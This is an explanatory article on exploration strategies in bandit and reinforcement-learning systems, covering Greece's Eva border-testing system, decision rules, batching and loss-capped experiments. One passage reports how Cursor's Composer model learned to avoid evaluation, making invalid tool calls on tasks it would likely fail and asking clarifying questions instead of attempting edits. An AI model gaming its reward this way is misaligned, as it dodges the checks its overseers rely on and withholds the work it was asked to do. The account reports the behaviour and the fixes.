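In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. A system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe how they built Eva and report its results. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, found few large-scale uses and singled out Eva.

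Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age and sex. Eva had to allocate about 5,300 tests each day before any of that day's results were known, and laboratories took up to two days to report. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, and fewer than 100 people arrived from some countries in two weeks. Infection rates could also change quickly, so the team discarded results after 14 days.

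With so few cases, the share of positive tests was an unreliable estimate of a country's infection rate. Its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the usual infection rate, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate. The team therefore used an empirical Bayes method, which combines each country's results with the average for countries under the same travel restrictions. If that average is 0.2% and is given the same weight as 200 tests, a country with one positive result in 50 tests gets an estimate of 0.56% instead of 2%. Each week the team also checked whether any region within a country needed a separate estimate.

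Eva gave each type of traveller a simplified Gittins index, its estimated infection rate adjusted upward for uncertainty. It repeatedly gave a test to the type with the highest index that still had untested passengers, at the entry point with the most tests left, until the tests or the passengers ran out. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain that the index counted the benefit of learning for only one more day, because exploratory results would soon be out of date.

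Because results were delayed, a type's index could also stay high until they came back, and Eva could use thousands of tests to learn the same thing. It therefore updated its records as soon as it allocated a test, using the expected result. At an estimated infection rate of 0.2%, each test added 0.002 of a positive result and 0.998 of a negative one, which left the estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty. The designers compared the allocations for 1 September with and without these updates. Without them, Eva would have tested more than half the arrivals from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000 travellers, but only about 30% from one with 2.89. With them, it tested nearly everyone from the second country and few from the first.

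The designers also deliberately made Eva's estimates less certain. Before each day's allocation, they reduced the weight of the evidence for every type, usually to between 10% and 50% of its original value. They adjusted the percentage so that each type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Exploration rose sharply in mid-August, when new travel rules for several countries made the earlier results less relevant.

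The table shows how many infected travellers without symptoms Eva found for each one that another policy would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing by cases per head in the country of origin | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Testing by deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Testing by share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

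Greece didn't run the other policies, so Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimated what those policies would have found by inverse propensity weighting, which adjusts each observed result for how much more or less likely the other policy was to produce it. Suppose Eva tested 40% of one day's arrivals from a country and found eight infected people. A policy that tested 18% of them would have found about $8\times0.18/0.40=3.6$. The adjustment is valid because Eva chose at random among passengers of the same type at the same entry point. The team excluded the few passengers whom border agents had chosen and the cases with the most extreme weights.

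Eva's advantage was smaller in October, when there were fewer arrivals and it could test 31% of them, up from 18%. Its October differences from the three policies based on public data were also within about one standard deviation of zero. The earlier advantage is clearer, and may be due to the public data including many people with symptoms and usually lagging infections among travellers by about nine days. Models that used 14 days of these data to identify high-risk countries did barely better than chance.

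None of the comparisons isolates the value of exploration, because the team did not estimate how a greedy version of Eva would have performed. About 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a greedy rule with the same estimates would not have tested. The average estimated infection rate among those tested was roughly 20% lower than it would have been under a greedy rule on the same day. But a greedy rule would soon have lacked the recent data those estimates relied on, and the designers feared that it would miss a sudden rise in infections in a country with moderate risk. Eva's estimates also led Greece to require a negative test before travel from some countries earlier than it otherwise would have. The team estimates that in the peak season this kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught.

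### Measuring drift in the logs

A team can estimate drift by comparing an option's results in different periods, but most of the variation may be noise. With 350 customers a week and a true conversion rate of 5.0%, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Two weeks will typically differ by 1.6 points even if the true rate has not changed.

To remove the noise, the team can average the squared differences between weeks that are $k$ weeks apart and subtract the amount expected by chance:

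$$D(k)=\text{average of }(x_{t+k}-x_t)^2-\frac{2s^2}{m},$$

where $x_t$ is the conversion rate in week $t$, $m$ is the number of customers a week and $s^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. Here the chance component is 2.7 squared points. If weeks that are ten weeks apart have an average squared difference of 3.7, then $D(10)$ is 1.0, and the true rate typically moves by 1 point in ten weeks. However, a year of records contains only 42 such pairs, and chance alone would move their average by about 0.7, so this is weak evidence of drift.

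The shape of $D(k)$ shows how the rate is drifting. If $D(k)$ keeps rising in proportion to $k$, the rate is wandering, and the expiry model underestimates how long old results stay useful. If $D(k)$ levels off, old results eventually provide no information about the current rate, as the model assumes. In that case, the team can estimate $h$ from the time $D(k)$ takes to reach half its final level. If that is ten weeks, or 3,500 customers, $h$ is about $\ln 2/3{,}500=0.0002$, and a finding lasts about 5,000 customers on average.

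Seasonality makes $D(k)$ rise and then fall again, because one December resembles the next more than it resembles June. The team should model such effects as features instead of discarding old data, but it needs at least two years of records to distinguish a yearly pattern from drift. Weekday effects need only a few weeks. To calculate margins of error, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues used regression to remove weekday effects and the overall trend from 88 days of estimated results for random testing, then checked whether what remained was correlated across days. They found no clear correlation beyond seven days. A team that wants to measure drift should leave the trend in, since the trend may itself be drift.

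The choice depends on drift in the difference between the options. If both checkout pages' conversion rates fall equally in January, the better page is still better. The team should therefore run both pages side by side, if only for a small random share of customers, and apply the same calculation to the gap between their conversion rates. Random assignment also prevents the common error of mistaking a change in who sees a page for a change in how well it works. If the system starts showing the challenger to more phone users, for example, the challenger's average rate may fall even though it works as well as before for each group of customers.

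The team can also predict each week's results from the previous 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks and see which window gives the smallest errors. When the records are too short for that, the team has to rely on knowledge of the field, as Eva's designers did when they talked to epidemiologists and settled on a 14-day window.

The estimate of $h$ will often be rough, and averaging the possible values of $h$ can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the team considers 0.0002 and 0.001 equally likely, and many customers remain. The average is 0.0006, which implies a life of 1,667 customers, just too short for the checkout test to break even. But the expected gain is proportional to the life of the finding, which is either 5,000 or 1,000 customers. The average life is 3,000 customers, so the test is worthwhile as long as the team will notice when the result no longer holds.

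## Choose a decision rule for the time available

Once a team has estimated how many decisions a finding will stay useful for, it can use that number to set how readily its rule drops an option that starts badly. The greedy rule drops options too readily, sometimes after a single failure. UCB always returns to a neglected option eventually, because its bonus for that option keeps growing. This is sensible when the future is unlimited, but wasteful near a deadline. Zhou and colleagues, whose simulations supplied the earlier comparison of standard rules, designed a family of rules between these two, which they call regularised greedy rules.

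### Adding imaginary successes

A regularised greedy rule tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest score

$$\frac{S+\alpha}{N+\beta},$$

where $S$ is the option's successes so far, $N$ is its number of trials, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are imaginary successes and trials that the team adds at the start. With both at zero, this is the greedy rule. With $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=0$, a page that has made no sales to its first 100 customers still scores 6%, enough to keep it ahead of a page known to convert 5%.

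An option's score doesn't change while it is idle, so the rule returns to an option that has fallen behind only if the leader's score drops. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a rule always settles on one option eventually, even if two are equally good. They split its regret into two parts. The first is a one-off loss of reward before the rule drops the worse options. The second arises if the rule settles on a worse option, and it grows with the horizon because the rule then earns less than the best option would at every later decision.

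Suppose there are two pages and $\beta=0$. The better page converts a share $p_1$ of customers and the worse one $p_2$, with gap $\delta=p_1-p_2$. After $N$ trials of the worse page, its score is about $p_2+\alpha/N$, which falls below $p_1$ after about $\alpha/\delta$ trials. Each of those trials loses $\delta$ sales on average, so the one-off loss is about $\alpha$ sales, whatever the gap.

A long enough run of bad luck can also make the rule drop the better page. Its sales have to fall roughly $\alpha$ short of what they should have been, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows. Zhou and colleagues' approximate upper bound on regret over $T$ decisions then becomes

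$$\frac{T\delta}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\alpha\delta}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)+\alpha .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best value,

$$\alpha=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{2\delta}\,\ln\frac{T}{T_0},\qquad\text{where } T_0=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{\delta^{2}} .$$

If $T$ is below the threshold horizon $T_0$, the best $\alpha$ is zero and the bound gives no reason to depart from the greedy rule. $T_0$ is also the number of customers at which the standard error of one page's measured conversion rate falls to the size of the gap. Over a shorter horizon, the measured rates are too noisy to rank the pages reliably.

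For pages that convert 5% and 4% of customers, $T_0$ is 475. The table compares the calibrated rule with the greedy rule, which chooses almost at random when success rates are this low. Zhou and colleagues show that if every option fails on its first trial, the greedy rule settles on each option with a probability proportional to its success rate. Here that gives it a 44% chance of settling on the worse page. The chance is still 44% when cases in which a first trial succeeds are included.

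| Decisions | Best α | Chance of settling on the worse page | Approximate bound on sales lost | Sales lost by the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 0 | 50% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 24% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 5.6 | 4.8% | 8.0 | 22 |
| 20,000 | 8.9 | 1.2% | 11 | 89 |
| 100,000 | 12.7 | 0.2% | 15 | 444 |

The rule has no separate test phase. If $\alpha$ were 5.6 and results matched the true rates exactly, the worse page would get about 200 of the first 500 customers and about 300 of the next 4,500.

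$T_0$ differs from the break-even horizon because it assumes a known gap, while the break-even calculation averages over the possible gaps. It is a coincidence that $T_0$ for pages with conversion rates of 5.0% and 4.5% is 1,900, the same as the break-even horizon for the checkout test.

The horizon in the formula should account for drift. If 10,000 decisions remain but each finding has a 0.001 chance of expiring per decision, the effective horizon is about 1,000 decisions, and the best $\alpha$ for the 5% and 4% pages falls from 7.2 to 1.8.

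With two options, setting $\beta$ to zero need not weaken the bound, because the bound depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through $\alpha-p_1\beta$. With three or more different success rates, the bound is better with a positive $\beta$, chosen so that every option's score starts close to a level just above the best option's rate.

### When the rates are unknown

The formula minimises an approximate upper bound on regret, and the approximation is strictly justified only for large amounts of regularisation. Zhou and colleagues found that the approximate bound stayed close to simulated regret at the moderate amounts they would use in practice, although regret slightly exceeded it in a few cases.

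A more serious problem is that the formula depends on the success rates, which the team is trying to learn. Zhou and colleagues' Horizon-Aware version replaces them with estimates, $(S+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ for each option, and recalculates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ whenever the count for the most-tried option has doubled. The Fully Adaptive version is for teams that don't know the end date either. It uses a horizon of at least 500 decisions per option at first, and later a growing multiple of the decisions made so far. After 5,000 decisions, the horizon it uses is about 14,600.

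Zhou and colleagues compared these versions with thirteen other rules in 24 configurations. Each configuration had two or five options, one of six horizons, and success rates either spread evenly between 1% and 99% or clustered around one-third. The table shows average regret with two options.

| Rule | Spread, 1,200 decisions | Spread, 3,200 decisions | Clustered, 1,200 decisions | Clustered, 3,200 decisions |
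|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 | 43.1 | 114 |
| Explore-then-commit | 25.2 | 46.9 | 14.9 | 25.8 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 7.92 | 9.62 | 13.8 |
| Optimistic Gittins index | 4.78 | 6.66 | 8.13 | 12.2 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.75 | 6.56 | 7.93 | 11.7 |
| Fully Adaptive | 4.16 | 5.54 | 7.28 | 10.2 |
| Horizon-Aware | 4.11 | 5.39 | 7.21 | 9.97 |
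| Same rule with the true rates known | 3.93 | 5.01 | 6.79 | 9.26 |

Horizon-Aware had the lowest regret of any usable rule in all 24 configurations, averaging 13.5% below the best of the thirteen competing rules. Fully Adaptive averaged 10.2% below the best competitor. That competitor was always either information-directed sampling or the optimistic Gittins index, both of which need heavy computation. Information-directed sampling weighs each option's expected regret against how much its result would reveal about which option is best. The optimistic Gittins index approximates the Gittins index with a discount factor that rises over time. With two options and 1,200 decisions, 5,000 runs took 6,211 seconds with information-directed sampling and 2.8 seconds with Horizon-Aware.

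The 13.5% figure slightly overstates the new rule's average lead. Information-directed sampling did not finish within the 24-hour limit in five of the longer-horizon configurations with five options, so Zhou and colleagues compared Horizon-Aware with the next-best rule there. In the clustered problems, Horizon-Aware's lead jumps from 8.4% to 20.5% at the first horizon where information-directed sampling is missing. Without those five configurations, the average lead is 12.6%.

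Thompson sampling explores as if there will always be time to use what it learns. On the evenly spread problems, it had 47% more regret than Horizon-Aware at 1,200 decisions, even though its prior matched those problems almost exactly. Knowing the end date isn't enough to explain Horizon-Aware's advantage, since explore-then-commit uses it too and did far worse.

The plain greedy rule did worst in these two-option problems, despite the paper's title, *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*. It lost about 0.035 successes per decision throughout, and its total loss over 1,200 decisions was ten times that of Horizon-Aware. Every run began with just one trial of each option, which is the worst case for a greedy rule. The good results for greedy rules in earlier sections depended on varied cases, many good options or plenty of initial data, none of which were present here.

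The simulations also provide little evidence about low conversion rates with small gaps. Horizon-Aware sets $\alpha$ to zero whenever the estimated gap is so small that $T_0$ exceeds the horizon. With 5,000 decisions, estimates of 4.6% and 4.4% trigger this even if the true rates are 5% and 4%. The rule then behaves greedily until the next recalculation. A team with a 5% conversion rate should simulate the rule on its own figures before relying on it.

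### A stop-loss for the challenger

The checkout team has an easier problem because it already knows that the incumbent converts 5.0% of customers. A regularised greedy rule with $\beta=0$ shows the challenger as long as $(S+\alpha)/N$ is at least 0.05, so it drops the challenger once its sales fall more than $\alpha$ below the incumbent's expected sales to the same customers. With $\alpha=1$, the challenger can go 20 customers without a sale, and each sale allows 20 more.

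If the challenger is worse, the trial loses about $\alpha$ expected sales no matter how much worse the page is, because a very bad page falls behind sooner. If the challenger's true conversion rate is 6%, the chance of dropping it by mistake is about 67% when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 9% when $\alpha$ is 6, according to Zhou and colleagues' bounds for a single option.

The rule with $\alpha=1$ breaks even at roughly 1,100 decisions, averaged over the team's prior for the challenger, while the best fixed-size test needed 1,900. With 10,000 decisions left, the best $\alpha$ is about 6 and the expected gain is about 12 sales, compared with 8 for the fixed test. The improvement comes from ending bad trials early and letting good ones continue without interruption.

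All of this assumes that each result arrives before the next customer. A rule that always picks the highest score sends everyone to the same page until the scores change. In the shop where customers take up to 14 days to decide, it would therefore show the challenger to all 700 people who come in during the first two weeks. The expected loss is 3.5 sales before the team learns anything, so the rule can't keep that loss within a limit of one sale.

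### Exploring in batches

Such delays are normal in large systems. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that recommendation services typically update in batches every few hours, to allow for computing, data processing and stability. Until the next update, the system cannot correct an overly optimistic estimate.

The choice of prior then matters much more than in a system that learns from every result. Suppose a team uses Thompson sampling to choose between the incumbent page and a challenger, and treats every conversion rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the challenger. The draw for the challenger then has a 95% chance of exceeding 5.0%. In a first batch of 1,000 customers, about 950 would see the challenger, at an expected loss of 4.75 sales if the 4.5% estimate is right. With the team's actual prior, about 310 would see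 it, and the expected loss would be 1.5 sales. A system that updated after each customer would have corrected most of this error within about a hundred customers. The paper argues for basing the starting belief about a new item on the performance of the items the service currently shows. It warns that excessive optimism, repeated across millions of bandit problems, wastes traffic on weak items and delays the discovery of strong ones.

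Many services explore uniformly by running epsilon-greedy in batches, and the team has to set the share of random choices in each batch. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), by researchers at Netflix and Columbia University, treats setting that share as an optimisation problem for a service that adds new items, updates its model daily and has a horizon of one or two weeks.

The objective is Bayesian regret as a function of the exploration rates. In simplified form, with $n_b$ users in batch $b$ and an exploration rate of $\varepsilon_b$, the planner minimises

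$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_b\Big[\varepsilon_b\,\ell_{\text{random}}+(1-\varepsilon_b)\,\ell_b(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{b-1})\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{random}}$ is the expected loss from a random item and $\ell_b$ is the loss from the current favourite. The favourite's loss depends on how much the service explored in earlier batches, which links the batches together.

The planner solves this by stochastic gradient descent. It simulates the remaining batches with item qualities drawn from the prior, calculates how a small change in each rate would affect the total loss, adjusts the rates to reduce that loss, and repeats. After each real batch, it updates its beliefs, solves the problem again for the remaining time, and applies only the next rate. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

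Suppose such a planner must choose between two new banners for a website, each with an expected click rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The website will show the banners for seven days and estimate their click rates only from visitors who got a random banner. A banner chosen at random has a click rate that is on average 0.56 points below the better banner's. After $m$ random visitors per banner, choosing the one with the higher estimated click rate reduces this average gap to $0.56\,(1-\sqrt{m/(m+475)})$ points.

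| Visitors | Exploration rates, by day | Expected clicks lost over the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 every day | 10% every day | 24.4 |
| 1,000 every day | 100%, then none | 15.3 |
| 1,000 every day | 100%, 16%, then none (best) | 15.2 |
| 200 on day one, then 1,000 | 100%, then none | 20.9 |
| 200 on day one, then 1,000 | 100%, 100%, then none (best) | 13.9 |

With even traffic, exploring only on the first day is almost as good as the best schedule. If the first day is quiet, it loses 7 more clicks than the best schedule, because the site chooses a banner after showing each one to only 100 people. Exploring at a constant 10% does poorly in the even week because the site learns most of what it needs when few days are left to use it.

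The study tested its planner on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and on Netflix data. The best rate of exploration depended strongly on the structure of the batches, and for some structures simple rules of thumb beat schedules derived from theory. The study also reports the surprising result that uniform exploration on a good schedule could do better than batched Thompson sampling.

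In the banner example, one reason may be that Thompson sampling goes on exploring on the last day, when the site should show everyone its favourite because there is no later decision for the results to improve. For two options with the same normal prior and equal numbers of records, Thompson sampling's expected loss per visitor is $1+\sqrt{r}$ times that of showing the favourite, where $r$ is $m/(m+475)$. By the end of the even week, the expected loss is 2.5 clicks per 1,000 visitors with Thompson sampling and 1.5 with the favourite.

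However, Thompson sampling did not lose in every setting, and uniform exploration keeps sending traffic to items that have already done badly. This waste matters little when the service can update its model only a few times. With dozens of updates, or a long list of mostly poor items, an adaptive rule has more chances to redirect traffic, so it should again outperform uniform exploration. A team can check which rule works better for its service by simulating both with its own batch sizes and prior.

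### A language model retrained on live use

Products built on language models now run similar loops. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company retrains Tab using data on which suggestions users accept.

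Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 batches a day of around 25 to 33 million requests each. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If users would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of $p-0.25$, so the model should show a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

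Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model chooses partly at random, and training then makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. This randomness provides the exploration, and there is no separate exploration rate to set. The method needs data from the version it is about to change, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

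The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%. The main gain was fewer interruptions.

Jackson and colleagues don't report how random the model's choices are, how many rejected suggestions the randomness causes, or how a version without it would have performed. Those figures would be especially useful here because showing nothing is like an incumbent with a known reward, since it always earns zero and produces no evidence about whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If a situation arises 1,000 times per batch and the model has learned to make a suggestion in only one of every 1,000 such cases, it gets about one new label per batch, which is little evidence for correcting a mistake. The enormous traffic therefore protects only common situations from lock-in.

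In March 2026, the company extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a cycle takes about five hours. Each new version must pass tests for serious regressions before release. In a live A/B comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This account gives no exploration rate or budget either.

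It does describe two failures in which the model learned to avoid evaluation. At first, the company discarded cases in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed this when monitoring how often the model edited code, and fixed it by changing the reward. Any team that learns from its own product's decisions should check what reward the system receives when no outcome is recorded.

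Feedback on Composer currently arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks in the background. Fewer updates would then fit into the same period, so the batch schedule would matter more.

### Starting from uneven records

Horizon-Aware and the batch planner start with little data, but a company replacing an existing system often has a long record of one option and almost nothing on the others. With such an uneven record, the cautious rule LCB suits short horizons and the optimistic rule UCB suits long ones, as an earlier section described.

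Sentenac and colleagues tested this with data from Avazu, a mobile advertising company. They simulated a firm choosing between its current model for predicting ad clicks and several new ones, with each model as an option and each click as a success. When one of the new models was better than the old one, LCB got more clicks over 3,000 decisions and UCB got more over 300,000. When none was better, LCB got more at both horizons, but by a smaller margin at the longer one. The combined rule, OTO, came close to the better of the two each time. Picking the model that was most accurate on the old system's records did worse than all three rules in every case.

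Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extend the approach to options that share features, so that a result for one option gives information about the others. They simulated 100 options with 20 features each, starting with 100 past records that covered ten options, none of them the best. Over 1,000 decisions, their algorithm, LinOtO, stayed close to the cautious rule. Over 8,000, it explored, and its regret levelled off much as the optimistic rule's did. They ran each setting only five times and leave open how to choose the parameter that controls the exploration budget. They set this parameter to 0.0001 in most experiments and to 0.01 in one with more records.

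The two algorithms also explore at different times. OTO's budget includes cautious choices still to come, so it can explore immediately and choose cautiously later if the results are poor. LinOtO must first build up its budget through cautious choices. With a fixed end date, OTO's order is better because exploring earlier leaves more decisions that can benefit. LinOtO's order suits an organisation that must show good results before it is allowed to experiment.

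The table gives a starting point for each combination of horizon, updates and records. The number of decisions should already allow for drift and delay, and the boundaries are approximate.

| Decisions left | Updates | Existing records | Rule to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the break-even horizon | Any | Incumbent well known | Keep the incumbent |
| A few dozen per user | After each result | None for that user | Epsilon-greedy with a low exploration rate, predicting from recent results |
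| Hundreds to thousands | After each result | Few for any option | Horizon-Aware, or Fully Adaptive if the end date is unknown |
| Hundreds to thousands | After each result | Incumbent well known, challenger not | Show the challenger until it falls $\alpha$ successes behind |
| Any number above break-even | One, after the test | Few for the challenger | Test and roll |
| One or two weeks of traffic | Daily | Few for new items | Uniform exploration, mostly in the first large batches, with rates recalculated after each |
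| Many thousands | Every few hours | Enough to set a realistic prior | Thompson sampling, switching to the favourite near the end |
| Far fewer than the records | After each result | Plentiful but uneven | LCB |
| Similar to the number of records | After each result | Plentiful but uneven | OTO, or LinOtO if options share features |
| Far more than the records | After each result | Any | UCB, or Thompson sampling with a realistic prior |

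## Cap the losses from exploring

A team that picks a rule from that table is trying to maximise its expected total, so it treats a loss in week one as offset by an equal gain in week eight. But later gains can't make up for some early losses. A company may run out of cash before the better page earns anything. A subscriber who cancels won't see the improved recommendations, and a patient harmed by a trial treatment gains nothing from the next patient's recovery. In such cases the team needs to limit losses as well as seek a high expected total.

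### Staying close to the incumbent

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to test new versions of a landing page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. They require that

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_s\;\geq\;(1-a)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t\leq T,$$

where $\mu_s$ is the true average reward of the option chosen at decision $s$, $\mu_0$ is the incumbent's, and $a$ is the share of the incumbent's reward that the company will risk. The left side minus the right side is the budget for exploring. Each use of the incumbent adds $a\mu_0$ to it, and each trial of an option that earns nothing removes $(1-a)\mu_0$.

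With $a=2\%$, each such trial requires 49 uses of the incumbent, so 10,000 decisions allow at most 200 trials. The first can come no earlier than decision 50, and the hundredth no earlier than decision 5,000. A challenger that converts 4.5% of customers, against the incumbent's 5.0%, loses much less per trial, so the same limit would allow 2,000 trials of it.

But the team doesn't know the challenger's true rate, so it has to assume the worst rate it can't rule out. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses UCB to pick an option. It tries that option only if the budget would stay above zero even if every uncertain option earned just the lower end of its confidence interval. Otherwise it uses the incumbent. As results narrow the intervals, the algorithm also revalues past trials, which frees some of the budget.

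At low conversion rates, this takes a long time. With the simplest interval in the paper and a 5% error rate, a page that converts 5% of customers needs about 27,000 trials before its lower limit rises above zero. A calculation designed for yes-or-no results needs far fewer. Seven sales from 145 customers give a lower limit of about 2.3%, if the team checks only once.

The 145-customer checkout test has an expected loss of 0.73 sales, but if the challenger might sell nothing, the test needs a budget of 7.1 sales. At $a=2\%$, building up that budget takes about 7,100 customers, or 142 days at 50 customers a day. If earlier tests show that no layout converts less than 4% of customers, about 1,300 customers are enough, which shortens the wait to 26 days.

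### What the cap adds to regret

The simplest way to meet the constraint is to use the incumbent until the budget covers the worst that unrestricted exploration could do. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret with $K$ alternatives is $\sqrt{KT}/(a\mu_0)$, while Conservative UCB's is

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{a\mu_0}.$$

For four alternatives, 10,000 decisions, a 10% allowance and an incumbent that succeeds half the time, these come to 4,000 and 280, compared with 200 without a constraint. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no rule can beat Conservative UCB by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if the constraint applies only at the end.

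The formula doesn't help with the checkout page, because with $a=2\%$ the extra term is 1,000 sales, twice what the incumbent would sell to 10,000 customers. A direct calculation is more useful. Without a cap, the best fixed test at this horizon used about 720 customers and gained about 8 sales. If the team has to allow for a challenger that sells nothing, it can show the challenger to only one customer in 50. The best plan is then to stop after about 100 trials, when half the customers have already visited, and the expected gain falls below one sale. Even this gain assumes that the team can adopt the challenger once its estimated sales rate is higher, whereas the strict constraint would make the team wait for proof.

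The cap is most likely to matter early on. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show users two items and learn only which one they prefer. In one set of simulations, the cumulative score of the better item shown had to stay at or above 95% of the incumbent's. An unconstrained rule fell as low as 83.9% and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but had 39% more regret than the unconstrained rule. Always using the incumbent led to 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative version.

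Part of that result comes from using the cautious rounds better. Comparing the incumbent with itself gives no information, so when the budget runs low, Deb and colleagues' algorithm pairs the incumbent with the most informative of the promising items. The constraint depends only on the better item in each pair, so this pairing is always safe by that measure, although the user may see one poor item.

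### Uncertain incumbents and actual losses

Many teams don't know their incumbent's exact success rate, which can make a safe option look unsafe. Suppose two identical pages convert the same unknown share of customers, somewhere between 4% and 6%, and the challenger's floor is 90% of the incumbent's rate. Comparing the challenger's lowest possible rate (4%) with 90% of the incumbent's highest (5.4%) suggests a shortfall of 1.4 points. But because both pages have the same rate, the challenger is above the floor by 10% of that rate, or at least 0.4 points.

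*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by putting a limit on the difference itself. The table shows simulation results for a 5% allowance, 20 past records and 200 new decisions.

| Method | Use of incumbent, varied records | Use of incumbent, incumbent-only records | Gain over incumbent, incumbent-only records |
|---|---|---|---|
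| Separate limits | 88.2% | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| Limit on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| Limit on the difference, past decisions revalued | 0.5% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

The percentages for incumbent use count the times the rule fell back on the incumbent for safety. When the records covered only the incumbent, a limit on the difference hardly helped until the rule also revalued its earlier decisions. The unconstrained rule earned more but broke the floor in 16.4% of those runs. Cheng also lets the team set a starting reserve, an amount it is willing to lose before it has built up any budget. A reserve of 7.1 sales would let the checkout test start on the first day. The simulations assume a correct linear model and no drift, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

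All these guarantees concern expected rewards, but actual sales vary much more. Over 10,000 customers, the incumbent's sales have a standard deviation of about 22, so even without exploration they fall more than 2% short of 500 nearly a third of the time. A finance department that watches actual revenue would see the limit broken and might blame the experiment.

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, limit the actual shortfall instead. At the checkout, each customer who doesn't buy uses up 0.05 sales of the budget, and each one who buys restores 0.95. For a single challenger, this is the stop-loss rule from the previous section. With several options, their algorithm tests in rounds and drops the worse half after each. Trials lose the most sales in the early rounds, before the algorithm has dropped the poor options, so it can put more of the budget there. With eight options, the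 most front-loaded split gives the three rounds 57%, 29% and 14% of the budget. Nouli and colleagues found that shifting the budget forward led to a better final choice than equal shares did.

A percentage limit also allows a larger loss the longer the system runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a method whose expected loss against a baseline grows only with the logarithm of time. It also cites a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues in which the loss stays below a constant if the baseline has some chance of choosing every option.

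None of these caps protects the individual. A customer who gets the experimental page doesn't benefit from the 49 other visits that allowed the experiment. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every choice must have an expected reward of at least $(1-a)$ times the baseline's. With $a=2\%$, the checkout team could show the challenger only if it already knew that the page converted at least 4.9% of customers, which is most of what the test was meant to find out.

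### Customers who leave

Losing a customer can be harder to recover from than a drop in budget, because the customer may not come back. In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of customers disengaging in an airline's emails to 130,510 loyalty programme members. Everyone got the same seven campaigns over a year. They used clicks on the first five to estimate how relevant the sixth and seventh were to each person, then tested whether the sixth's relevance affected clicks on the seventh.

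Among people for whom the seventh email was equally relevant, a one-point higher relevance score for the sixth was associated with about 6% higher odds of a click. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than definitive. The scores are based on people's past clicks, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to click.

In their model, a customer leaves for good with probability $p$ after each recommendation that falls below the customer's tolerance threshold. No rule can keep everyone, because the platform makes its first recommendation before it knows anything about the customer. They also prove that with some product ranges, standard rules such as UCB and Thompson sampling eventually lose every customer, because they keep recommending products that the customer can't tolerate. The greedy rule can also fail, because random variation in feedback makes it switch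 products too often.

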